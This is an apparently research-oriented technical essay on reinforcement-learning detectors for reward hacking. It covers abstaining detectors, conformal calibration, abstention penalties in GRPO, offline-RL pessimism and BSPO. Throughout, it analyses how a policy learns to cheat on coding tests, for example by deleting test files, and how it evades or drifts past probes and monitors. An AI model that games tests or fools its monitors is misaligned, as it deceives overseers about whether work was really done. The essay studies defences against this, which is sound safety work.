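Conformal calibration is a simpler way to set abstention thresholds, and it doesn't restrict the class of detectors. Suppose a designer wants at most 5% of cheating rollouts to pass as honest, and has 99 labeled cheating rollouts that were not used to train the detector. The detector scores these 99, and afterward answers "good" only for scores below the fifth-lowest. If a new cheating rollout comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined set, so it has a 5% chance of passing.

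The designer can use 99 honest rollouts in the same way to decide when the detector may output "bad", and have it abstain on scores in between. This works for a detector of any quality, because a poor one abstains more often.

The argument no longer holds when the distribution changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* with measurements of aircraft wing noise. They built intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time, but when they changed the mix of test cases, the intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Weighting each calibration case by how much more common it had become restored the figure to 90.8%.

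The weight is the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x). Designers often have to estimate such ratios, but they can compute this one from the current and starting policies because a language model assigns a probability to each of its outputs. But the ratios can be extreme. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token rollout 1% more likely, the whole rollout becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

Extreme weights leave little usable data. A common estimate of how many equally weighted examples a weighted sample is worth, the effective sample size, is

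(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose that out of 1,000 calibration outputs, 990 have weight 0.1 and 10 have weight 50. The weights sum to 599 and their squares to about 25,010, so the effective sample size is 599²/25,010, or about 14. The ten heavy outputs account for 83% of the total weight, so a single wrong label among them shifts an estimated error rate by about 8 percentage points. Even if the detector judges all ten correctly, its true error rate on outputs like them could plausibly be as high as 26%.

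Weights also cannot help with outputs that the starting policy would never produce, since no calibration example represents them.

### When the policy depends on the detector

The new distribution also depends on the detector's own mistakes. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. In the paper's setting, a scientist trains a model to predict how well proteins work, then designs new proteins that the model rates highly. The relationship between a protein and its quality stays fixed, but the training data influence which proteins the scientist tests. Similarly, labeled rollouts shape the detector, the detector shapes the reward, and the reward shapes the policy's next rollouts.

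Fannjiang and colleagues correct the calibration with weights that account for this dependence. For each calibration example, they work out the test distribution that would have arisen if that example and the test case had been swapped. This takes one extra fit per example for some simple models, but for a language-model policy it would require repeating reinforcement learning for every calibration rollout.

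A less demanding option is to split the data so that the calibration rollouts aren't used to train the detector. For a given detector, the policy then doesn't depend on those rollouts, and ordinary likelihood-ratio weights are valid. But once the calibrated thresholds start to determine rewards, the policy depends on the calibration rollouts through the thresholds. After each change of thresholds, the designer would need fresh calibration rollouts or a method that accounts for several rounds of feedback.

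Fannjiang and colleagues tested data splitting on proteins from the shell of a virus, with 10,000 calibration sequences. Their intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, however strongly they optimized the designs. At the strongest setting, though, more than 17% of the designs received an infinitely wide interval. Such an interval excludes no values and so amounts to an abstention, which means coverage stayed near 90% partly because the method abstained on these designs.

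In a smaller experiment with fluorescent proteins, ordinary weights that ignored the feedback still gave valid intervals, though these were mostly wider than necessary. This is mildly reassuring for designers who cannot compute the full weights, but a regression on a few hundred proteins is very different from a language model in training.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

Since large likelihood ratios cause much of the trouble, a designer could cap them. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a second policy optimized for reward. It caps the probability the second policy gives each output at k times the probability under the safe policy, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

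Suppose the only two outputs are cheating and honest work, and the safe policy cheats 1% of the time while the optimized policy cheats 90% of the time. With k = 5, the cap lowers the probability of cheating from 0.90 to 0.05 and leaves honest work at 0.10. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a policy that cheats a third of the time. With k = 1 it cheats 9% of the time, and with k = 0.1 it cheats 1%, the same as the safe policy. A cap that sounds strict can therefore permit a lot of cheating when the optimized policy rarely does honest work.

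For this reason, Prinster and colleagues choose k from data. They begin with a very small cap and raise it in steps. At each step, they use weighted outputs from earlier policies to estimate how often the capped policy would misbehave, with an allowance for the worst case. They stop before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. The expected rate of misbehavior is then at most the tolerance plus a term that is small if replacing one calibration example would hardly change the cap.

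In a test where a small language model designed synthetic sequences, without a cap more than 80% of samples soon broke the constraints. The method kept violations near the chosen tolerance, and moderate caps slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a designer with an unlucky set could end up with a riskier policy. It also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses by using a faster approximation and adding a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate among all the candidate policies. If no candidate passes with the margin included, the system falls back to a safe policy.

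With this margin, the chance of selecting a policy that exceeds the tolerance approaches a level the user sets, but only as the amount of data grows. The proof also requires a finite list of candidates and a minimum probability for every action, which is hard to meet when an action is a whole text. The tests with real feedback were small and covered breast cancer diagnosis and stock selection. The language-model test used a fixed series of checkpoints, so the policy never responded to the calibration.

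Both methods need true labels for the calibration outputs. They keep the policy near outputs that people have already checked. This complements a detector that abstains, but it also limits how much the policy can learn.

### How well the assumptions fit real training

PQ learning and conformal weighting assume a fixed target, so the same input must always have the same correct label. A written definition of cheating can meet this condition if the detector sees everything relevant to it. A probe on the policy's activations may not meet it, because representation drift can cause a cheating rollout to produce activations that once accompanied honest work. Reading the text with a frozen copy of the original model restores the assumption. The copy may still misjudge new kinds of cheating, but PQ learning covers such errors.

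Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that some detector in the class is always right. If the best detector is wrong on a fraction η of the old rollouts and of the new ones, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. When η is 1%, that is around 10%.

The class must also be small compared with the number of rollouts. The next table gives the number of labeled rollouts needed to bring each guarantee to 10%, with δ = 0.05. This means ε* = 0.1 for PQ learning and a second term of 0.1 in Kalai and Kanade's bound. Each method also needs an equal number of unlabeled rollouts.

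| Class of detectors | VC dimension | PQ learning | Kalai and Kanade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval on one feature | 2 | 18,000 | 400 |
| Linear rule on 22 features | 23 | 240,000 | 6,600 |
| Linear probe on 4,096 activations | 4,097 | 61 million | 1.8 million |

These are worst-case figures, and a real detector may need far fewer. Still, Wong and colleagues sampled only 102,400 rollouts in a whole run, with 256 per step from 16 attempts at each of 16 prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version of their theorem for a single batch chosen by an adversary who fully knows the detector. For 256 rollouts and an interval, it limits errors to 39% of the batch. For classes with a VC dimension of 14 or more, the limit exceeds 100%.

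A designer could pool rollouts from many steps, but collecting 6,600 rollouts at 256 per step takes 26 steps, and the policy changes during that time. The theory therefore fits best when a detector uses a few features closely tied to the misbehavior, like the 22 that worked well for Jiang and colleagues. For a large probe or a language-model judge, the theory supports the general strategy but gives no useful number.

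### Refitting the region as the policy changes

An abstention region chosen from current rollouts is already fixed when the policy produces later ones, so the repeated-error argument applies again and the designer has to keep refitting the region. If the detector misjudges 5% of rollouts at one refit, and the policy then moves by a total variation distance of 0.1, the error can reach 15% before the next refit. The designer should therefore schedule refits according to how fast the policy is changing, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

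Experiments on refitting have changed the detector without letting it abstain. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained language models to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. With frozen probes, the models soon satisfied the probes completely but remained harmful. With probes updated after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially, and an honesty score for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes could still detect both properties afterwards. However, the less harmful models often produced disrupted text and almost never refused outright.

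Each update retrained those probes on the same labeled texts with fresh activations, so it corrected for changes in the network but not for new kinds of misbehavior. The training method also differed from a reward penalty because it adjusted the model directly along the probe's gradient. In reinforcement learning, Wong and colleagues found that their specialized probe caused drift in new runs, but not in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its training examples. A detector may therefore need examples from the run it supervises.

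Theory also covers a detector that updates after every case. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced a model in which an adversary slips cases of its own into a stream of ordinary ones, and abstaining on the adversary's cases is free. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that if the learner knows the ordinary distribution, it can limit its mistakes over T cases to

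d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

while abstaining on no more than two ordinary cases on average. Over 102,400 rollouts, that is at most 80 mistakes for an interval and about 920 for a linear rule on 22 features. For the linear probe in the table, the limit is larger than the number of rollouts.

A designer can approximate the ordinary distribution by sampling from the starting policy. The learner must also see the correct label after every case, including those on which it abstained, which is harder to arrange. Blanchard and colleagues give bounds for learners that see labels only for the cases they judge, but for linear rules these bounds grow with the fifth power of the number of features when the adversary adapts, as a policy in training does.

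Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these labels automatically, and if they were easy to get, there would be little need for a learned detector. Without new labels, refitting can only make the detector abstain more as the policy's outputs become less like the old examples. To recover the lost coverage, someone has to label some of the outputs on which the detector abstained.

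## What penalty an unjudged output should carry

People may label an unjudged output later, but training needs a reward for it now. The simplest choice is R − κ, and the designer has to decide how large the abstention penalty κ should be.

### Free abstention as a loophole

Suppose that passing the tests earns 1, failing earns 0 and λ is 1. Honest work passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average. The detector abstains on 10% of honest work and, for simplicity, never flags any of it. The policy can also use an unfamiliar cheat that always passes. The detector abstains on 80% of these cheats and catches 10% of those it judges.

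If the detector had no reject option and caught 10% of all cheats, cheating would earn 0.9. With a reject option and no penalty for abstaining, the detector judges only 20% of cheats and catches 10% of those, or 2% of the total, so cheating earns slightly more, at 0.98.

Leaving unjudged outputs unpenalized does more harm when the detector's forced verdicts would have been informative. Suppose the detector catches 70% of the cheats it judges. If it had to judge them all, cheating would earn 0.3 on average, less than honest work. If it abstains on 80% of them and those go unpenalized, it catches only 14% overall. Cheating then earns 0.86, more than twice as much as honest work.

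### The threshold

With an abstention penalty, the average rewards in the original example are:

- 0.98 − 0.8κ for the cheat
- 0.4 − 0.1κ for honest work

Honest work earns more than cheating only if 0.7κ exceeds 0.58, so κ, the penalty for an unjudged output as a fraction of the penalty for a detected cheat, must be more than about 83%.

For the general rule, let h be what honest work earns before penalties and g what the cheat earns. Let u_h and u_c be the shares of each on which the detector abstains, and let q be the share of judged cheats that it catches. Honest work earns more than cheating when

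κ(u_c − u_h) > g − h − λq(1 − u_c)

If the detector abstains more often on cheats than on honest work, dividing by u_c − u_h gives the threshold:

κ > (g − h − λq(1 − u_c)) / (u_c − u_h)

Suppose each output the detector abstains on receives a penalty κ. If the detector abstains equally often on honest work and cheating, κ lowers the average reward for both by the same amount and can't change which is higher. If it abstains more often on honest work, raising κ lowers the average reward for honest work more than the average reward for cheating.

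*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a related condition for a system that samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Subtracting an uncertainty score from that estimate prevents reward hacking if the score is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. A misbehavior detector needs a more specific condition, because honest work can be atypical too.

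The next table keeps everything else in the example fixed and changes how often the detector abstains on honest work.

| Honest work left unjudged | Threshold for κ | Honest reward at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 1.45 | −0.18 |

Once the detector abstains on more than about 22% of honest work, κ has to exceed λ, so an unjudged output loses more than a detected cheat. At 40%, honest work earns less than 0 on average. An empty answer that the detector recognizes as harmless earns 0, so training would push the policy to give empty answers.

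The threshold also depends on how often honest work succeeds. Wong and colleagues used three sets of coding problems, on which their starting model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. At those rates, the threshold in the example would be 1.11, 0.86 and 0.70. Easier problems reduced cheating in their experiments and would also allow a smaller abstention penalty.

A designer can measure u_h on honest rollouts from the starting policy. Estimating u_c is harder because it concerns cheats that nobody has seen yet. The designer can estimate it by leaving a known kind of cheating out of the detector's training data and measuring how often the detector abstains on it. This estimate will probably be too high for later in training, because a positive κ favors cheats on which the detector seldom abstains.

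### What κ does within a group

The threshold comes from comparing average rewards, but GRPO compares only rollouts within a group. Like any uniform penalty, κ cancels if the detector abstains on the whole group. This helps when the task itself is unfamiliar and the policy is working honestly, because κ doesn't discourage the policy from attempting such tasks. But κ also doesn't discourage cheating if every rollout in the group is an unjudged cheat.

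Suppose a group contains eight unfamiliar cheats, and the detector passes two and leaves six unjudged. The two that passed receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 1 − κ. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 for any positive κ, even 0.01. Training then reinforces whatever made those two cheats look familiar to the detector. A designer who wants a small κ to have a small effect in such groups can use a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division.

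The same arithmetic can make honest work more uniform. If eight honest rollouts all pass and the detector abstains on one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38.

### Honest work that looks unfamiliar

Suppose the policy finds a better honest method that passes 60% of the time, but the detector abstains on 80% of the attempts. The method's average reward is 0.6 without an abstention penalty and about −0.06 with κ at 0.83. With that penalty, training would favor an empty answer over the best honest method available.

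The unfamiliar method earns more than ordinary honest work only if κ, the penalty for an unjudged output, is below 0.29. Deterring the unfamiliar cheat takes a κ of at least 0.83, so no single value can do both. Because the detector abstains equally often on the method and the cheat, κ reduces their average rewards by the same amount, and the cheat always earns 0.38 more.

A designer can soften this by subtracting κ only when the tests pass, so that honest attempts that fail and earn nothing are not also penalized. The cheat always passes, so it still earns 0.98 − 0.8κ. Ordinary honest work now earns 0.4 − 0.04κ, because only 4% of attempts both pass and go unjudged. The threshold, where these two rewards are equal, falls to κ = 0.76. At that value, the unfamiliar honest method earns 0.23, which is less than ordinary honest work but more than an empty answer.

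In practice, a policy may respond more broadly than these averages suggest. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model that could answer a problem or abstain, with a penalty for wrong answers. Here the policy abstains rather than a detector, but the designer also has to set a penalty relative to a computed threshold, which was 2.34. With the penalty at 80% of the threshold, the model abstained on 3% of held-out problems, compared with 2% before training. At 125%, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the others. The calculation predicted roughly where behavior would change, but at four times the threshold the model abstained even on problems it had always solved. An excessive κ could likewise discourage honest work that the detector would have judged correctly.

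### Cheats that the detector confidently passes

An abstention penalty has no effect on a cheat that the detector always judges honest. Suppose such a cheat is harder to carry out and passes the tests only 70% of the time. Without the penalty, it earns less reward than the unfamiliar cheat. Once the penalty κ is above 0.35, it earns more, and training shifts toward it.

| Average reward | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.83 | κ = 1 |
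|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest work | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Unfamiliar honest method | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Unfamiliar cheat | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Confidently passed cheat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raising κ increases this cheat's lead over ordinary honest work from 0.30 to 0.40. It also replaces a cheat that the detector at least flagged as unfamiliar with one that the detector misclassifies as honest work. The replacement happens only if the policy can find such a cheat. The experiments with systematic errors suggest that it often can if it occasionally produces the cheat at the start.

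A large κ also gives the policy a lot of information about what makes the detector abstain. Wong and colleagues measured signal strength as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward. With κ = 0.83, honest work alone produces a ratio of about 0.21, while the ratio for their language-model judges never exceeded 0.15.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Giving doubtful cases a low reward is an established idea in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset without trying new actions. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent that can experiment benefits from optimism, because a high estimate for an uncertain action leads it to try the action and learn its true value. An offline algorithm can't correct its estimates this way, so optimism would lead it to choose actions whose value the data barely support.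 It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead, which also makes it avoid good actions that are poorly represented in the data.

The benefit of pessimism is that the data need to cover fewer policies. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), algorithms without pessimism need data that cover every policy they might consider. A pessimistic algorithm can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

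Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) implemented the idea in *MOReL* with something very close to an abstaining detector. They trained models to predict how a simulated robot would move, then trained a policy inside those models. An "unknown state-action detector" labels a situation as known only if the prediction there is reliable. If the policy enters an unknown situation, the simulation moves to a permanent halt state with a reward of −κ.

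For a suitably large κ, a policy's value in this pessimistic simulation provably can't exceed its real value by more than a small error, which depends on how accurate the model is in known situations and how well it reproduces the robot's starting positions. A policy that looks good in the simulation is therefore likely to be good in reality. But the simulation may greatly undervalue a policy that soon enters unknown situations, so it may rule out some good policies.

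Kidambi and colleagues trained four prediction models and called a situation unknown if any two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. They varied that threshold on a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward. The thresholds in this table are multiples of the largest difference between two models' predictions on the training data.

| Threshold | Value in the pessimistic simulation | Real value |
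|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halting | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The policy's real value was highest at an intermediate threshold. Without halting, the simulation overestimated the policy's value by about 850. The strictest threshold caused frequent halting, which made the policy hard to optimize, and the policy did even worse than with no pessimism. The comparison covers only one task, but it shows that choosing when to abstain can matter as much as choosing the penalty.

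The size of the penalty hardly mattered in these robot tasks, provided it wasn't a bonus. The runs in the table used a penalty of zero, which was enough because halting already deprives the robot of all the reward it would have earned by continuing. Abstaining without a penalty is more dangerous with a coding agent, which keeps its reward for passing the tests if the detector abstains and κ is zero. The closest equivalent to halting would be to give every unjudged output a reward of 0, which is the same as subtracting κ = 1 only from passes.

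Pessimism can also be gradual. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's strict division into known and unknown with MOPO, a similar method that subtracts a penalty. The distance penalty that Miao and colleagues used for reward models also has an adjustable strength. For a misbehavior detector, a gradual penalty would spare slightly unusual honest work, but it would also let a policy move toward unfamiliar cheating with only a small penalty at each step.

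Researchers disagree somewhat about whether offline learning needs deliberate pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) pursues an alternative and shows formally that restricting a policy to actions found in the data amounts to planning for the worst outside the data.

### Behavior-supported policy optimization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the worst-case approach to language models. Its method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), gives the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data wouldn't contain at that point in the text. The experiments use a reward model that predicts human preferences about response quality, not a misbehavior detector.

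The method works with the value Q(s, a), the total reward that the policy can expect after adding token a to text s. Reinforcement learning usually estimates this with a Bellman operator, a rule that updates each value from the values one step later. Let P_data(a | s) be the probability of the token in the reward model's training data. The modified operator sets Q(s, a) to

- r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if P_data(a | s) > 0
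- Q_min otherwise

The first line is the ordinary operator. r is the immediate reward, s′ is the text with the new token added, and a′ is the token that the policy chooses next. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards get a little less weight. Q_min is r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest possible reward, so no sequence of tokens can have a lower value.

An unsupported token also lowers the value of the supported tokens that lead to it. Suppose that after a supported token, the policy continues with supported text 90% of the time, which has a value of 1, and chooses an unsupported token 10% of the time, which has a value of −15. Without discounting, the first token's value is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6. If training reduces the chance of the unsupported token to 0.1%, the first token's value rises to about 0.98.

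Dai and colleagues prove that this effect disappears once the policy uses only supported tokens. The modified values of those tokens then equal the ordinary ones, and training converges to the best policy within the supported region. By contrast, subtracting an ensemble's variance can change the ranking of familiar responses too.

BSPO can also target its penalty more precisely than a method that penalizes whole rollouts. It uses PPO with a critic, a second network that estimates values at each point in the text, so the penalty falls mainly on the token that left the supported region and the steps leading up to it. GRPO has no critic and would penalize every token in an unjudged rollout equally.

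#### Deciding which tokens are unsupported

A language model gives every token some probability, so the condition P_data > 0 would exclude nothing. In practice, Dai and colleagues treat a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is no higher than 0.0001. The predictions come from the reward model, which keeps its original next-token output layer and adds a new one for the reward. During its training, the next-token loss has a weight of 0.01 relative to the preference loss. If the policy chooses an unsupported token, the critic learns a value of −15 for the resulting text.

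When the lowest reward was −10, penalties of −10, −15, −20 and −25 gave similar training curves. The probability threshold mattered more. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked well, but learning was slower at 0.001, which probably excluded legitimate tokens, and at 0.0000001, which probably allowed unfamiliar ones.

*Saffron-1* (2025) describes an extreme case of unreliable reward predictions. Its reward model predicts a reward for every possible next token. If a token never appears in the training data, part of the output layer for that token is never trained, and the predicted reward can be arbitrary. The method therefore excludes such tokens from its search for good responses.

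#### Supported and unsupported responses

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable rewards. They paired responses that a policy produced during ordinary PPO training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and used a larger "gold" reward model to label the better response in each pair. The rankings from the smaller proxy model, which supplied the training rewards, matched the gold model's on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Two repeat runs gave 71.56% and 74.81% for supported responses, and 62.25% and 59.01% for unsupported ones.

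The gap is consistent, but unfamiliarity may not explain all of it. Unsupported responses were more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to exploit the proxy's errors. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same training step would help separate the two explanations.

The gap is also too small for a penalty on unsupported responses to separate correct judgments from errors cleanly. If half the pairs were unsupported, abstaining on them would remove about 63% of the proxy's errors, along with 43% of its correct judgments. Suppose a misbehavior detector abstained at the same rates, on 63% of cheats and 43% of honest work. With the other numbers from the payoff example, κ would have to exceed 2.8, and honest work would earn about −0.8. The errors on supported responses would remain whatever the value of κ.

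#### Comparison with KL penalties and ensembles

BSPO did better in training than we might expect from this calculation. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and measured true quality with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary PPO and most of the other methods overoptimized, so the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. With BSPO both scores rose, and its final gold score was the highest of any method tested for all three proxies.

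The researchers also counted unsupported tokens during training. The number per response rose sharply as the ordinary methods overoptimized, but stayed low with BSPO. This supports their explanation, although a method that penalizes unsupported tokens should produce fewer of them.

KL penalties of various strengths worked only while the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point, whereas BSPO continued to improve the gold score at larger KL divergences. A KL penalty measures distance from the initial policy, but the reward model's reliability depends on its own training data. That data may cover some responses far from the initial policy and miss others close to it. BSPO still included a KL term in its reward, so the comparison doesn't show that the term is unnecessary.

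The comparison also included ensembles of four reward models, which can fail when all four overrate the same unfamiliar response. BSPO avoids that problem by checking the response against the training data instead of looking for disagreement among models.

The gold model in these tests was a reward model, which makes the setup somewhat artificial. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues trained on the original preference data and had GPT-4o compare the results. This table shows how often each trained policy beat the initial model.

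| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO was the only one of the three to improve between the two checkpoints. It also did best when the researchers added noise to 15% of the proxy's training labels.

#### Applying it to misbehavior

BSPO detects unusual text, so it can miss cheating that consists entirely of ordinary text. For example, the short command that deletes a test file also appears in plenty of honest work. Each of its tokens may be well supported even if the detector's training data never included that command in a dishonest context.

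Honest code contains rare tokens, such as new function names. If 0.1% of honest tokens fell below the threshold, about 39% of 500-token rollouts would contain at least one, and so would more than 99% of 5,000-token rollouts. Long agent tasks would therefore need either a much lower false-alarm rate per token or a measure of support for whole actions, such as editing or deleting a file.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which arises on unfamiliar tasks. If a prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, it may have no supported response. Every response would then receive the worst value, so the penalty would give the policy no useful direction.

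### Fair, pessimistic and too pessimistic

The fair value of κ is mλ, the average penalty that unjudged outputs deserve if a share m of them are cheats. This value changes as the policy learns. In the payoff example there are no cheats at first, so the fair κ is zero and cheating earns 0.98. As cheating spreads, m rises, but the fair κ doesn't reach 0.83 until cheats make up about 38% of all rollouts. (The detector then abstains on cheats amounting to 30% of all rollouts and on honest work amounting to 6%.) A designer who kept updating κ to the fair value could therefore end up with a policy that cheats more than a third of the time. Preventing this requires a higher κ than the current m justifies.

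Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a formula for how much higher. Suppose an adversary can make bad outcomes more likely but pays a cost, measured by KL divergence, for departing from the estimated probabilities. The resulting reward is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

The average is over the rewards that the output might deserve. A large β penalizes the adversary's changes heavily, so the formula gives the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, it gives the worst possible reward. An ensemble's mean and minimum are therefore the two extremes of this formula. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

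Applied to an unjudged pass that deserves 1 if it is honest and 0 if it is a cheat, the formula gives these penalties:

| Chance that it is a cheat | Ordinary average | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as for the KL penalty on the policy, but they point out that the two can differ. The table shows why a designer might want to use different values. A KL coefficient of 0.001 is realistic for training a policy, but in this formula it produces a penalty of almost 1 whether the chance of cheating is 10% or 50%, so the detector's probability estimate would hardly matter.

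The variance-based version can be too pessimistic. With a 50% chance of cheating and β at 0.1, it gives a reward of −0.75, even though the correct reward can't be below 0. The variance is also hard to estimate with a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at about 71% for five members. A more basic problem is that errors in the probabilities the formula uses lead to errors in the reward.

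Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model instead. They repeatedly sample 64 responses to a prompt and pick the one the reward model scores highest. They then train the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still fitting the human preference data. This should reduce high scores that the data don't support while preserving those that the data firmly support.

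The method was tested on summarization with models of about one billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the trained policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty during training | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
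| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training produced a usable policy only with pessimism. But the pessimistic model's best result was only 0.6 percentage points above that of the ordinary model with a KL penalty. Pessimism had a clearer advantage in writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes good policies look bad, so training excludes them. In their experiments, for example, adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The best policy was far from the reference policy, and the KL penalty kept training from reaching it.

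An abstention penalty and a KL penalty can also overlap, since both discourage unusual outputs, including honest ones. If a designer sets each as if it were the only safeguard, the policy may learn to do little more than repeat familiar solutions. The designer could instead tune them together, measuring both cheating and honest success, and lower the KL penalty first if the detector reliably abstains on unfamiliar cheats.

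## Dropping unjudged outputs or sending them to a stronger judge

An abstention penalty can't distinguish unfamiliar cheating from equally unfamiliar honest work, so a designer may prefer to drop unjudged outputs from the update or send them to a stronger judge.

### What a dropped output still does

Dropping a rollout from a GRPO update stops it from directly changing the probability of its own tokens, but the update still depends heavily on whether the group's mean and standard deviation include its reward.

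A group of eight attempts might contain three unfamiliar cheats that pass the tests and go unjudged, two honest attempts that pass, and three honest attempts that fail.

| The three cheats in the group average | Advantage of an honest pass | Advantage of an honest failure | Sum over the five judged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Counted with a reward of 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −2.32 |
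| Counted with a reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

If the cheats count with their full reward, the judged rollouts' advantages sum to a negative number, so the update makes judged outputs less likely overall. Since probabilities must sum to 1, other outputs become more likely, including the cheats that the designer meant to ignore. Counting the cheats with a reward of 0 has the opposite effect. The reward recorded for a dropped output therefore works like a weak bonus or penalty. (A language model's outputs share parameters, so real updates are less tidy than this.)

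Wong and colleagues left dropped rollouts out of both the mean and the standard deviation. They still applied the KL penalty to those rollouts, to keep its total comparable with runs that dropped nothing. Dropping rollouts shrinks the effective batch. If only one rollout in a group remains, or if all the remaining rollouts have the same reward, the group contributes only its KL penalty.

### Slowing a cheat without reversing it

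In the payoff example, the detector judges only a fifth of the unfamiliar cheats, and the update ignores the rest. The judged cheats earn an average reward of 0.9 and honest work earns 0.4, so in a mostly honest group a judged cheat scores about 0.5 above average. Averaged over all the cheats, with the ignored ones counted as zero, the advantage is 0.1, without dividing by the standard deviation. If unjudged cheats kept their full reward, it would be 0.58. Dropping them slows the learning of the cheat to about a sixth of that speed, but training still favors it.

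Dropping an output has nearly the same effect as giving it the average reward of the judged rollouts in its group. For an unjudged pass in a mostly honest group, that amounts to an abstention penalty of 0.6. As cheating spreads, the average rises toward 0.9 and the penalty shrinks to 0.1, so dropping protects less. The policy also gets little information by then. If nearly every rollout is the unfamiliar cheat, a group of 16 keeps about three, and in 73% of the groups that keep exactly three, all three have the same reward.

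If unjudged outputs are dropped, whether training favors a cheat depends only on the cheats that the detector judges. In the variant where the detector catches 70% of the cheats it judges, those cheats earn an average reward of 0.3, less than honest work, so training slowly discourages the cheat. The same cheat earned 0.86 when abstention carried no penalty. Dropping unjudged outputs therefore stops cheats from earning reward when the detector abstains, and it works if the verdicts the detector does give are good.

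Dropping also does less harm to the unfamiliar honest method that passes 60% of the time. The detector judges a fifth of that method's attempts, and those average 0.6, so training reinforces the method at a fifth of the normal speed. The cheat that the detector confidently passes benefits too. Training keeps all of its rollouts, so its advantage over honest work is 0.3, three times that of the unfamiliar cheat.

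### Dropping what the detector flags

In the closest experiment, run in the coding environment, Wong and colleagues dropped the rollouts that a detector flagged, a method they call screening. The detectors had no reject option, so these rollouts had been judged bad rather than left unjudged. Screening uses no penalties, whereas a designer with an abstaining detector could penalize the clear cases and drop only the doubtful ones.

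With probes, screening prevented drift because flagged rollouts no longer lost reward, so training did not directly push the policy to lower its probe score. But the policy still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

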